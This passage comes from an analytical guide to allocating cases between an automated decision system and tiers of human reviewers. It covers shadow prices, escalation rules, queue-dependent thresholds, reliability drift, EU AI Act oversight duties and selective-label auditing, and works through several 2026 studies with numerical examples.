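Errors fall from 475 to 340 a week, compared with 367 when only specialists review cases. About half of that 27-error difference comes from choosing the right cases for seniors. If the service reviewed the same 900 cases but gave seniors a random 100 of them, the reviews would avoid about 121 errors a week instead of 135.

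The combined system makes 340 errors, fewer than the system (475) or specialists (438) would make alone. Seniors alone would make 279, so the combined system does not show complementarity by the strict definition. But seniors would need 10,000 slots a week to decide every case, and they have 100. If they used those 100 on band E and the system decided everything else, there would be 440 errors.

Under direct assignment, specialists make about 48 errors in band D, and no senior sees any of those cases, even when the specialist found the case baffling. The design also depends on how well the service predicts difficulty. If some band C cases are as hard as those in band E but have an ordinary risk score, they will go to a specialist or to nobody.

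*PLACO* (2026) applies the same idea to groups of people. It uses the AI's output to predict the label each person would give, then picks a subset of people whose expected contribution justifies their cost. Like the tier in the example, the subset is chosen before anyone has read the case.

### Two prices for two tiers

The marginal value of a specialist slot is still 0.07 errors, but the marginal value of a senior slot depends on whether the service is adding or losing one.

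Adding one senior slot avoids 0.13 more errors. Band E is already covered, so the senior reviews a case in band D, avoiding 0.06 more errors than a specialist would. The specialist who would have reviewed that case reviews one in band C instead, which avoids another 0.07.

Losing a senior slot adds 0.27 errors. A band E case moves from a senior to a specialist, which adds 0.20. To make room, the specialist gives up a band C case, which adds 0.07.

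The two figures differ because the 100 senior slots run out exactly where band E ends. With the specialist price at 0.07, any senior price between 0.13 and 0.27 produces the same assignment. The right figure is 0.13 for deciding whether to hire and 0.27 for deciding whether seniors can spend a day on training.

An added senior slot avoids 0.13 errors and an added specialist slot avoids 0.07, so adding a senior slot avoids more errors for the money only if it costs less than about 1.9 times as much. Promoting a specialist avoids a further 0.13 − 0.07 = 0.06 errors per slot if they become as accurate as the other seniors and keep the same number of slots.

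### Letting specialists escalate

Suppose the service requires a specialist to read every case in band E before a senior does, and the specialist's opinion doesn't improve the senior's decision. Seniors still decide all 100 cases, but the first readings take 100 specialist slots that would have gone to band C, so the reviews avoid 128 errors instead of 135.

A first reading is more useful if specialists can tell which cases they are likely to get wrong. Once a specialist has read case $x$ and formed a view $v$, the service should escalate it if

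$$P(\text{specialist wrong} \mid x, v) - P(\text{senior wrong} \mid x, v) > \lambda_{\text{senior}}.$$

The value of the specialist's slot does not appear because escalating the case does not recover the slot already used on it. This makes escalation harder to justify than it looks, because it doesn't save a specialist slot the way sending a band E case directly to a senior does.

Suppose specialists read all the cases in bands D and E and say which ones they are unsure about, with these error rates:

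| Band and specialist's view | Cases | Specialist error rate | Senior error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| E, sure | 50 | 6% | 4% |
| E, unsure | 50 | 54% | 16% |
| D, sure | 300 | 4% | 3% |
| D, unsure | 100 | 36% | 15% |

The averages match the original error rates in both bands. Senior reviewers take the 50 unsure cases in band E and use their remaining slots for half of the unsure cases in band D. Specialists use their last 300 slots on band C. Together they avoid 137.5 errors, 2.5 more than under direct assignment.

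That gain is small and depends on a strong assumption. If specialists' doubts were unrelated to their mistakes, the same procedure would avoid only 121 errors. The service should therefore test the doubts before relying on them. In a pilot, specialists can record how sure they are of each answer while seniors judge the same cases separately. This would show whether the doubtful answers are wrong more often and whether seniors do better on them.

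Even in the favourable example, specialists make about 15 errors a week on cases in bands D and E that they feel sure about, and those cases never reach a senior. Escalation can also overload the seniors, because the service does not know in advance how many cases specialists will escalate. Specialists would be unsure about 150 cases a week, but seniors can take only 100. If specialists are blamed for mistakes but not for unnecessary escalations, they will probably escalate more than 150.

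### Two readers and a senior reviewer

When two specialists read a case separately and disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the case can be sent to a senior even if neither specialist felt unsure. If there are two possible answers and each specialist errs independently at rate $e$, they disagree on a share $2e(1-e)$ of cases. In band D, where $e$ is 12%, they disagree on 21% of cases and are both wrong on 1.4%. If seniors decide the disputed cases and err on 6% of them, the final error rate is about 2.7%, lower than a specialist's or a senior's alone.

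To achieve this accuracy, specialists use all their slots reading the 400 cases in band D twice, and senior reviewers use about 84 slots settling the disagreements. The remaining 16 senior slots can go to band E, but nobody reviews band C. The service avoids about 115 errors, 20 fewer than under direct assignment. Double reading fewer cases does not help either, because under the example's assumptions a specialist slot is worth more for a first reading of another case than for a second reading. The answer could be different for a service with spare specialists, or one where a missed case does much more harm than a false alarm.

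Assuming that reviewers' errors are independent is also optimistic, since two people with the same training tend to find the same cases hard. If the correlation between their errors in band D were 0.3, both would be wrong on 4.6% of cases, and final errors there would double from about 11 to 22. Seniors would have fewer disputes to settle because more mistakes would go unnoticed.

#### Using the system as one of the readers

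The automated system has already answered every case, so a specialist can provide the second answer, but must do so without seeing the system's output. If the two agree, the answer stands. If they disagree, the case can go to a senior. The table shows how often the system and the specialist disagree in each band if their errors are independent, and how much a senior then adds.

| Band | System and specialist disagree | Specialist wrong when they disagree | Senior error rate | Errors avoided per senior slot |
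|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| C | 21% | 33% | 5% | 0.28 |
| D | 35% | 24% | 6% | 0.18 |
| E | 48% | 34% | 10% | 0.24 |

An extra senior review slot is best used in band C, on a case where the specialist disagrees with the system. Specialists do fairly well in this band, but the system is right on 85% of cases there, so a specialist who disagrees with it has a one-in-three chance of being wrong. The 400 band C cases that specialists already read each week would produce about 82 disagreements. Using an extra senior slot on one of these avoids 0.28 errors, more than twice the 0.13 it would avoid under direct assignment.

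Moving the existing seniors from band E would gain almost nothing, because each of their slots already avoids 0.27 errors. The value of having seniors review disagreements also depends on their doing as well on disputed cases as on others. If they erred on 15% of the disputes in band C instead of 5%, each slot would avoid 0.18 errors, which is still more than 0.13. A service that plans to hire another senior should therefore find out how its seniors do on these cases.

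### Reviews that law or policy requires

Some reviews are mandatory, regardless of their gain. A contract may guarantee certain customers a human decision, or a regulator may require a person to check a particular type of case. The service should set aside capacity for these reviews first, then route the other cases based on the capacity that remains.

Suppose specialists must review 200 cases in band A each week. They add 4 errors because they are less accurate than the system on these cases. They would otherwise have reviewed 200 cases in band C and avoided 14 errors. The requirement therefore raises the weekly total by 18 errors, from 340 to 358.

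For a review that takes one slot, the cost of the requirement is the shadow price minus the gain from review,

$$\lambda_r - G_r(x),$$

as long as the number of such reviews is small enough not to change the price. In this case it is 0.07 − (−0.02) = 0.09 errors per review. A compulsory senior review in band A costs much more, 0.27 + 0.01 = 0.28 errors, so 65 of them would do about as much damage as the 200 specialist reviews. A rule that specialists must see every case in band D costs nothing, since they see them all anyway.

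A requirement may have good reasons that an error count leaves out, such as giving people a chance to explain their circumstances. Whoever sets the rule can use the calculation to see how many errors the requirement adds, and to judge whether a version that adds fewer would serve the same purpose.

#### The EU's human oversight duty

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but it does not require people to review every decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, these systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The oversight measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. A service that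 reviews a small share of its cases could therefore comply, but the people responsible for oversight need the means to intervene in any of its cases.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it. If two reviewers disagree, a senior reviewer can settle the matter in favour of the match only by verifying it separately and becoming the second person to confirm it. The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

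As of October 2026, the duty does not yet apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) places creditworthiness assessment and recruitment in the first group and medical devices in the second. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but a separate provision covers systems meant for public authorities.

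These dates come from an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not change the wording of Article 14. But it allows the Commission to limit certain requirements, including those of Article 14, for some Annex I products if other EU law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones, so medical device makers cannot yet be sure exactly which requirements will apply.

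### Adding automated tiers

A service can also add an automated step between the first model and the reviewers. In *The Differential Reasoning Router*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this at the online furniture retailer Wayfair. The task was to decide whether a photograph met the 11 rules for a product's main image. The router could accept a fast model's answer, run a version of the same model that reasons before answering, or send the case to a person.

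The router predicts the chance that each version is right, $\hat p_d$ for the direct one and $\hat p_r$ for the reasoning one. It first sends a case to a person if both versions will probably fail or if neither has a high enough chance of being right. For the rest, it chooses the reasoning version when

$$\hat p_r(x) - \hat p_d(x) > \lambda\,\Delta C(x),$$

where $\Delta C$ is the extra cost of reasoning and λ is the shadow price of the reasoning budget. The rule for people has no such price. Lyu and colleagues tuned its thresholds to keep human review below 20% on one set of images, and on the 1,405 test images the share came out at 21.7%. A team with a firm limit would have had 24 more cases than it could handle.

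| Method | Accuracy | Human review | Reasoning tokens saved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct model only | 68.0% | – | 100% |
| Reasoning model only | 69.3% | – | 0% |
| Router using the models' stated confidence | 82.0% | 20.0% | 55.2% |
| Lyu and colleagues' router | 82.8% | 21.7% | 66.2% |

Most of the improvement in accuracy comes from human review, which the scoring always counts as correct. If people had reviewed a random 21.7% of the images and the reasoning model had decided the rest, accuracy would have been 76.0% under the same scoring, so choosing the cases well added about seven points. The confidence router did almost as well with slightly less review, so the new router's main advantage is that it uses fewer reasoning tokens. The figures from Lyu and colleagues imply a saving of about 25% compared with the confidence router, although they at one point describe it as more than 60%.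 The 66.2% saving is relative to using the reasoning model on every image.

The reasoning version was not a more accurate tier for hard cases, as the results for the router's three groups show.

| Where the router sent the case | Cases | Direct model right | Reasoning model right | Both wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct model | 570 | 76.7% | 78.6% | 12.8% |
| Reasoning model | 530 | 75.1% | 79.6% | 12.5% |
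| Person | 305 | 39.7% | 33.8% | 50.8% |

Reasoning lowered accuracy by six points on the cases that went to people. A chain that always passed difficult cases from the fast version to the slower one would have cost more and given worse answers. The service should estimate how much an extra automated tier would help with each type of case, as it does for reviewers.

The assumption that people are always right is weakest on the subjective rules, where human review is most needed. The two versions never failed together on the six objective rules, such as whether the image contains text, but they did on 6% to 17% of images for each of the five subjective rules, such as whether the product is the main focus. Human reviewers can disagree about the subjective rules too. If reviewers erred on a tenth of the cases they received, overall accuracy would fall to 80.6%.

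#### An AI judge in front of the reviewers

When people must approve every output before release, an automated check can still save review time by rejecting bad drafts first. In *When to Screen, When to Bypass*, Lin and Zhang (2026) model such a workflow as a network of queues. AI workers produce drafts, an AI judge may screen them, and people approve the final version. Drafts that fail either check return to the workers. The best way to use the judge to maximise approved outputs depends on which resource is scarce.

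An example with invented numbers shows why. The workers can produce 1,000 drafts a week, including rework, and 80% of drafts are good. The judge rejects 10% of the good drafts and 75% of the bad ones, which leaves 720 good and 50 bad drafts for people to read. The example assumes that people make no mistakes.

| Human reviews available | Approved with no screening | Approved with full screening | Approved with the best mix |
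|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 770 | 616 | 720 | 720 |
| 900 | 720 | 720 | 765 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 720 | 800 |

With 770 human reviews available, the judge raises output because people waste less time on bad drafts. With 1,000, people could read every draft, so the judge's only effect is to send 80 good drafts back for unnecessary rework. Between those two levels, the best policy is to have the judge screen about 43% of the drafts and send the others directly to people, even if the judge could screen more.

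Lin and Zhang also find that the order of priority can reverse depending on whether people or workers are scarce. Suppose the judge is strict on one type of task, rejecting many good drafts but letting few bad ones through, and lenient on another. When people are scarce, the strictly judged tasks should get screening first because the drafts that pass are more reliable. When workers are scarce, the leniently judged tasks should come first because they create less rework. These results come from theory and simulation and concern the number of approved outputs. They do not cover services where some automatic decisions take effect without review.

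#### When to pay for a human check

*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents SCALE, a method for answering a question about a whole set of cases, such as whether 1% or 3% of a chatbot's answers break a safety rule. After each result, SCALE sends the next item to the AI for scoring, to a person for labelling, or to the AI first and then to a person if the score leaves enough doubt. It stops when the evidence is strong enough to meet the error rates set in advance.

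A human label adds less information after an informative AI score, because the score has already resolved some of the uncertainty. In numerical experiments that varied the price of human review, SCALE cost up to 36% less than using only people or only AI, whichever was cheaper. The saving reached 39% when the test had to be more certain. Savings were largest at intermediate prices for human review. The method relied almost entirely on people when their reviews were cheap and almost entirely on the AI when they were very expensive.

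These savings do not carry over directly to routing, because a hospital has to decide every patient's case, while SCALE can leave individual items undecided once its estimate of the overall rate is good enough. SCALE also assumes that human labels are correct, so a service whose specialists make mistakes would need a more reliable source of answers.

### Record why a case moved up

A case may be escalated because it is difficult or because the tier below ran out of time or computing budget, and these reasons call for different responses. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Karnam and Joshi, 2026) describes a system in which this distinction matters. The system passes text through three AI tiers, modelled on a frontline worker, a clinical supervisor and a compliance officer. Each tier can label the text safe or unsafe, or escalate it, and a clinician sees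 the text only if all three tiers escalate.

At each tier, the system samples a language model until one of the three labels is clearly the most common. If the sampling budget runs out first, the system escalates the case. With budgets of 10 or 50 samples per tier, it escalated every case to the clinician.

The formula for dropping a label explains why. After $m$ samples for each label, the leading label's estimated probability must exceed another's by more than

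$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(12m^2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of a mistake. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1. With $\delta = 0.05$, the required difference stays above 1 until $m = 24$, or 72 samples across the three labels. A tier with a budget of 50 would therefore escalate even if the model gave the same answer every time. The smallest budget that produced any decisions in the experiment was 75.

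We therefore can't infer anything about the text from an escalation at a budget of 50. Karnam and Joshi acknowledge that their system doesn't distinguish an exhausted budget from a deliberate request for a specialist, and propose recording which one occurred. A request is evidence that the case is difficult, so it can raise the estimated gain from a senior review. An exhausted budget is a reason to allow more samples or to rank the case for review by its original risk score. A budget of 50 also consumed more tokens than a budget of 100, because each tier used its whole budget before passing the case on.

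With 100 samples per tier, the system incorrectly flagged 9.5% of safe chatbot responses (about 4 of 42), compared with 15.9% (about 7 of 44) for a single call to the model. The intervals overlap widely, so the difference could be chance. More sampling did not reduce the share of unsafe responses labelled as safe, which was 28.3% (about 32 of 113) for both methods. None of those responses reached a clinician, because a tier does not escalate a case when it is confident, even if it is wrong. Karnam and Joshi found mislabelled examples among these misses, so the true rate may be lower. The reduction in false alarms, if real, took 80 to 90 model calls per case instead of one.

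A system can also escalate a case before the model has finished. *Trace-Aware Routing for Cost-Effective Human–AI Collaborative Labeling* presents a router that checks an AI labeller's written reasoning after each step to find the earliest point at which a person should take over. Stopping early saves computation but may send a person a case that the AI would have resolved in the next few steps. To stay within a fixed budget of human labels, the router prioritizes cases where the person and the AI are likely to disagree. The paper reports higher labelling accuracy than several baselines with the same human budget. A service that adopts this approach should check that its reviewers are right when they disagree with the AI.

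The reason for escalation matters just as much between human tiers. A specialist near the end of a shift may escalate a band C case without having read it. A senior who reviews it avoids 0.10 errors on average, but could avoid at least 0.27 by using the same slot for a band E case. Unless the form records that the specialist ran out of time, the senior will assume the case is difficult and review it first.

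## Adjust the threshold for queues and for drift in the model

The weekly budget in the worked example limits how many cases the specialists review, but it does not account for when those cases arrive. Reviewers may have nothing to do in the morning and a long queue by the afternoon, and they cannot recover the idle time. Every case sent to them also delays the ones behind it.

Suppose a reviewer completes $s$ = 100 cases a day on average, and an average of $a$ cases arrive each day. In the standard model, cases arrive independently of one another and review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The mean time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is then

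$$\frac{1}{s-a} \text{ days}.$$

One more arrival adds $s/(s-a)^2$ days of delay on average, counting its own time and the extra wait for everyone else.

| Arrivals per day | Mean time per case (days) | Cases waiting or under review | Total delay added by one more case (days) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 95 | 0.2 | 19 | 4 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 100 |

With an eight-hour day, the mean time per case is 24 minutes at 80 arrivals a day and 96 minutes at 95. At 95 arrivals, an extra case takes 0.2 days itself and delays the other cases by a total of 3.8 days. At 100 arrivals, reviewers could in principle keep up, but the queue grows without limit because they never recover the time they spend idle.

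This is a problem for the static shadow price, which fills all 800 specialist slots. If cases arrive at random over a five-day week, 160 a day reach a team that completes 160 a day, and the backlog keeps growing. Sending only 720 cases a week would cut the mean time to half an hour, but it would give up 80 reviews in band C and add 5.6 errors a week.

### A threshold that rises with the backlog

The service can avoid most of that loss by choosing the threshold according to the current queue. Let $q$ be the number of cases waiting or under review, and $V(q)$ the expected cost of everything that happens from now on. When case $x$ arrives, an automatic decision costs $L_{\text{sys}}(x) + V(q)$. Escalating the case costs a review fee $c$ and makes the queue one longer, for a total of $c + V(q+1)$ if reviewers make no mistakes. The service should therefore escalate when

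$$L_{\text{sys}}(x) \ge c + \bigl[V(q+1) - V(q)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the loss from the delay that the case causes. It is a shadow price that depends on the backlog, so we can write it as $\lambda(q)$. If reviewers make mistakes, we replace $L_{\text{sys}}(x)$ with the gain from review, $G_r(x)$.

Calculating $V$ exactly takes a computer, but there is a simple approximation. An extra case keeps the queue one longer until it next empties. If cases keep arriving at the same rate, that takes $(q+1)/(s-a)$ days on average. With a cost of $h$ for each day that a case waits,

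$$\lambda(q) \approx \frac{h\,(q+1)}{s-a}.$$

Suppose the specialists can complete 160 reviews a day, the service normally sends them 144, and delaying one case by a day does as much harm as 0.1 errors. The service pays its specialists anyway, so there is no fee to count, only the harm from delay. Sending one more case then does as much harm as 0.1 × (q + 1)/16 errors, where q is the number of cases already in the queue. Cases in band C, with a gain of 0.07, should go to a specialist only when the queue has ten or fewer cases. The limit is 23 for band E and 27 for band D.

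Under this rule, band C cases join the queue only when it is short. The specialists are almost never idle, and they avoid about 108 errors a week, compared with about 102 when the service sends a fixed 720 cases. The mean time rises only from 30 to 35 minutes. The approximation overstates the price when the queue is long, because the queue shrinks by 60 cases a day instead of 16 once band C cases stop joining it.

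### What Wang and Rachev prove about backlog and drift

Wang and Rachev study this rule for a team of equally fast reviewers who never make mistakes. They prove that the best policy is a threshold on the risk score and that the threshold never falls as the backlog grows. The proof requires that each additional case in the queue add at least as much cost as the one before. One step assumes that the minimum of two convex functions is convex, which is not true in general, but comparing the costs at successive queue lengths confirms the result.

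Wang and Rachev also consider reliability drift, a change over time in how often the system errs at a given risk score. After a new kind of scam appears, cases scored at 15% might be wrong 30% of the time. Automatic decisions then do more harm, which is a reason to lower the threshold and review more cases. But more cases also compete for the reviewers, so their time becomes more valuable, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold falls or stays the same during drift if, at every risk score, the added loss from an automatic decision is at least as large as the rise in the value of reviewers' time. The threshold may also fall when this condition isn't met.

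The case of a fully occupied team shows why the proof needs such an assumption. Suppose drift raises the system's error rate by half in bands A to D of the worked example, while band E stays at 45%. The gain from specialist review becomes 33 percentage points in D, 15 in E and 14.5 in C. The 800 slots go to the same bands as before, but the static shadow price roughly doubles from 0.07 to 0.145, and errors rise from 367 to about 500 a week. The service can lower the threshold only by letting the queue grow, which works if the drift is short.

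Wang and Rachev's last theorem applies to a service that forbids automatic decisions above a certain level of risk. If more cases above that level arrive on average than reviewers can complete, the service must either break this rule or let the queue grow without end, whatever threshold it uses.

In the worked example, a ban on automatic decisions with more than a 25% risk of error would send 500 cases a week to the specialists, all from bands D and E. If drift pushed band C over the limit, they would have to review 1,500 cases a week. With 800 review slots a week, the service can keep both the ban and a stable queue only if drift is present less than 30% of the time. Even a stable queue can be very long. Two weeks of drift would add 1,400 cases to the backlog, and clearing them with the 300 spare slots in each normal week would take almost five weeks.

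### What their simulation adds

The theorems do not show how much a service would gain by adjusting its threshold, so Wang and Rachev simulated a moderation service that receives ten posts a minute. Its five reviewers each complete 1.2 posts a minute, or six posts a minute in total, although the paper gives the total as 7.5. The costs below combine errors, review fees and delay.

| Policy | Average cost | Posts waiting or under review | Severe error rate |
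|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Adjusts to the backlog only | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Adjusts to the backlog and drift | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

On these figures, tracking the backlog accounts for about 97% of the saving. Tracking drift as well hardly changes the cost, but it cuts severe errors almost in half.

The comparison exaggerates the benefit because the fixed threshold is poorly chosen. Wang and Rachev say it causes massive queues, but its queue is the shortest of the three. With only 0.22 posts in the system on average, the five reviewers would be idle about 96% of the time. Standard queueing formulas, applied to the paper's settings, suggest that a fixed threshold of 0.3 would cost about 23 a minute. That is lower than all three reported costs if those are also per minute, as the figures for the fixed threshold imply.

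The evidence on drift is also limited. In the simulation, drift doubles the loss at every risk score, so it adds no loss at a score of zero. The theorem's assumption would therefore hold only if drift never made review time more valuable. The threshold fell during simulated drift, but this is a numerical result for one set of parameters. Episodes of drift also lasted only five minutes on average, short enough for a queue to absorb, whereas the paper is motivated by retraining that can take hours or weeks.

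Wang and Rachev suggest lowering the threshold automatically when a statistical test detects a change in the input data. This test can miss reliability drift, because the system may start making more errors on cases that look the same as before. It can also raise an alarm when the inputs have changed but accuracy has not. To measure reliability drift directly, the service needs recent automatic decisions with known answers.

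### Content moderation with a live queue

Lykouris and Weng study a queue in which the automatic decision takes effect while a post waits for review. The system immediately leaves each post up or removes it, and a reviewer may later reverse the decision. A wrong decision does harm in every period until someone corrects it or people stop viewing the post.

They give two reasons why a pair of fixed thresholds wastes reviews. The first is that the posts with an average harm closest to the borderline are not always the ones most worth reviewing. Suppose every post of one type has a harm of either +0.1 or −0.1, equally likely, where a negative value means that the post is beneficial. The average is zero, exactly on the borderline, but a review would reduce harm by only 0.05 per post in each period. Posts of another type have a harm of +5 in 10% of cases and −1 in the rest. Their average is −0.4,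 so the system leaves them up, but a review would reduce harm by 0.5, ten times as much.

The other reason is that arrivals and staffing change while the thresholds stay fixed. On a large platform, even a small error in setting them can add a lot of work. At Facebook's volume and staffing in spring 2023, sending another 0.01% of posts to review would have given each reviewer 400 more cases a month.

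Their own rule, BACID, compares the harm that a review could prevent with the queue. For a post of type $k$, let $r_k$ be the expected loss per period without a review, $\ell_k$ the number of periods for which people view the post, and $Q_k$ the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The platform sends the post to review if

$$\beta\, r_k\, \ell_k \ge Q_k.$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how long a queue the platform accepts. Reviewers work on the post type with the largest product of queue length and review speed, starting with the oldest post of that type.

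The main simulation has two types of post, each with a lifetime of up to 500 periods. With a lifetime of 500 and the recommended $\beta$, the rule admits borderline posts when five or fewer are waiting, but admits the other type only when at most one is waiting. A post that people will view for longer can justify a longer queue, because more harm is left to prevent when a reviewer reaches it.

#### How far the rule can fall short

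Lykouris and Weng measure performance by average regret. This is the loss per period beyond that of an idealised benchmark with the same review capacity but no waiting within a chosen window of time. For a fixed window, they prove that BACID's regret grows no faster than

$$\sqrt{K\,\ell_{\max}} + K,$$

where $K$ is the number of post types and $\ell_{\max}$ is the longest lifetime. They also show that in some settings every deterministic policy that stays the same over time has a regret of at least $\sqrt{\ell_{\max}}/6$, so no such policy could improve on the square root.

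Sending no posts to review, or all of them, does worse than BACID. Suppose one post arrives each period and the reviewer has a 50% chance of finishing a review in that period. If the platform sends no posts, its regret is at least half of $r\ell$, the total loss from one unreviewed post. If it sends all of them, its regret is at least one-sixth of $r\ell$, because the queue grows until the reviewer reaches posts only after people have stopped viewing them. When post lifetimes quadruple, both lower bounds quadruple, but the square-root term in BACID's bound only doubles.

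The bounds leave out constant factors, so they can't predict the loss on a particular platform. They are also weak when there are many types of post, but one version avoids this by grouping types that take similar time to review. Another version has to learn the loss rates from delayed reviews, which adds a term proportional to $K\ell_{\max}/\sqrt{T}$ that shrinks as the number of periods $T$ grows.

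The main simulation cut review capacity from nine reviewers to two for the last 1,000 of every 5,000 periods. BACID's average regret stayed close to zero. One of the policies it beat was given the arrival rates and staffing for every period but not the queue length, so BACID's advantage came from more than a good forecast of the workload. As in Wang and Rachev's model, the simulated reviewers never made mistakes.

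### When AI output outgrows review

Software development offers evidence of what happens when automated output grows faster than review capacity. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per developer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it.

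Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The company thus raised its threshold for human review, and the remaining reviews also became lighter. Requests written by AI took about 20% longer to merge after their first human review than comparable requests by the same developers.

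The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But reversals can miss defects that take months to appear, and the growing volume of changes dilutes the share reversed. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit its use, so other firms may see smaller effects.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports more mixed results from a dataset of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. The share of requests with no trace of AI that humans reviewed stayed at about 80%. The median gap in review rate between these and AI-assisted requests was 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the results by contributor eliminated it. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for every type of request, which suggests that reviewers paid less attention to each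 line.

### Errors that return as rework

An error that gets past review can come back as a complaint, an appeal or a repair, and take up more of the same team's time. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that either does each task itself or reviews an AI draft. If a review takes $r$ hours, an error escapes with probability $p(r)$, and fixing it takes $\mu_R$ hours on average, then AI reduces the team's workload only if

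$$r + p(r)\,\mu_R < \tau_H,$$

where $\tau_H$ is the average time a person needs to do the task without AI.

Reducing the average task time does not always shorten the queue, because waits also depend on how much task times vary. In one example, a manual task takes an hour. An AI-assisted task takes half an hour to review, but 15% return for repairs averaging about 2.3 hours, so the overall average is 0.85 hours. When 0.5 tasks arrive per hour, the mean wait before work starts is 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it. At 0.9 tasks per hour, the mean wait is almost five hours without AI and just over three with it. When the team is close to its limit, the lower average affects the wait more than the occasional long repair does.

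In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a heavy workload weakens review. When they made risky drafts more common, the best threshold for checking a draft rose from an error risk of about 11% to about 33%. The threshold rose even though there were more risky drafts to catch, because each check held up a longer queue. These figures are illustrative, and the model treats the whole team as a single reviewer.

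Rework can also make it counterproductive to raise the threshold in a routed service. If each error later takes $k$ slots of the team's time, then reviewing a case that needs one slot has a net cost of

$$1 - k\,G_r(x) \text{ slots}.$$

With $k$ = 6, a specialist review in band C of the worked example uses a net 0.58 slots, while a review in band D saves a net 0.08 slots. If the service stopped reviewing the 400 cases in band D, it would free 400 slots a week but create 432 slots of rework. A service should therefore record how often errors return and how long they take to fix before it tries to shorten a queue by reviewing less.

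### Ways to relieve an overloaded queue

Raising the threshold works immediately and needs no new staff, but the service accepts more errors. Rushed reviews also let more errors through, though less visibly, so a service should track how thorough its reviews are as well as how many it completes.

Adding staff keeps the reviews but costs money, including pay for some idle time. A small increase can make a large difference near full capacity. In the queue with 95 arrivals a day, raising the completion rate from 100 to 110 a day cuts the mean time from 0.2 days to 0.07. The queue is shorter because reviewers are idle about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

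Extra staff give only temporary relief if the workload keeps growing. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, calculates that when the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed review capacity delays overload by 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the workload delays it by only 11.4 years if growth then continues at the same rate. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left before overload.

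Capping submissions slows that growth. According to Naito, the preprint server arXiv introduced a limit of two submissions a month per person in 2026. A cap on numbers alone still lets the workload grow if people send longer or more complicated documents. Naito therefore proposes estimating the workload from features a computer can count, such as pages and patent claims, and making submissions beyond the cap wait. In simulations, this postponed overload by a median of three years compared with expanding review alone. However, the parameters were assumptions, and in most runs the advantage disappeared if the effect wore off within about six years.

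A cap reduces access because people with urgent or legitimate submissions have to wait, and those with more resources may find ways around it. It also suits only services that can turn work away, such as journals and patent offices, and not hospitals, which can't limit how many patients need a diagnosis.

Stopping automatic decisions avoids their errors but causes delays. If the service in the worked example stopped them for every case, the specialists would need 12.5 weeks to decide one week's arrivals. Stopping automatic decisions only for the case types affected by drift is more practical, provided the specialists can clear the backlog afterwards.

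Cases need an interim outcome while they wait for review. A bank can hold a suspicious payment, which protects the account but may leave a customer unable to pay rent. A platform has to leave a reported post up or hide it until a reviewer is free. The service should choose an interim outcome for each type of case before it switches off automatic decisions, and include any harm from that outcome when it estimates the harm of delay.

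## Audit the cases nobody reviews

A service can stop automatic decisions for the case types affected by drift only if it knows which types they are. Suppose a new kind of case raises the system's error rate in band B of the worked example from 4% to 15%. The system now makes 375 errors a week there instead of 100, but the records of completed reviews look the same as before because no reviewer sees band B.

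This gap in the data is called selective labels, because the service learns the right answer only for the cases it chose to review. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the term to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, whose main example was bail. A court can find out whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases them. Medicine has long had the same problem, which it calls verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients get the definitive test.

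Reviewed cases don't represent the unreviewed ones, because the router selected them for being unusual. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. When the target was to send 10% of all scans to people, the methods sent 38% to 48% of the scans that showed a collapsed lung.

A router that learns from reviews as they come in can also create the gap. The system errs on 15% of band C, so there is a 20% chance that the first ten reviews find no errors ($0.85^{10} \approx 0.20$). A router that then sets its error estimate to zero stops sending band C to reviewers and never gets the reviews that would correct the estimate. An estimate that starts too high does get corrected. If the first ten reviews find four errors, the router keeps sending band C cases, and the estimate falls towards 15%.

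### Drawing the sample

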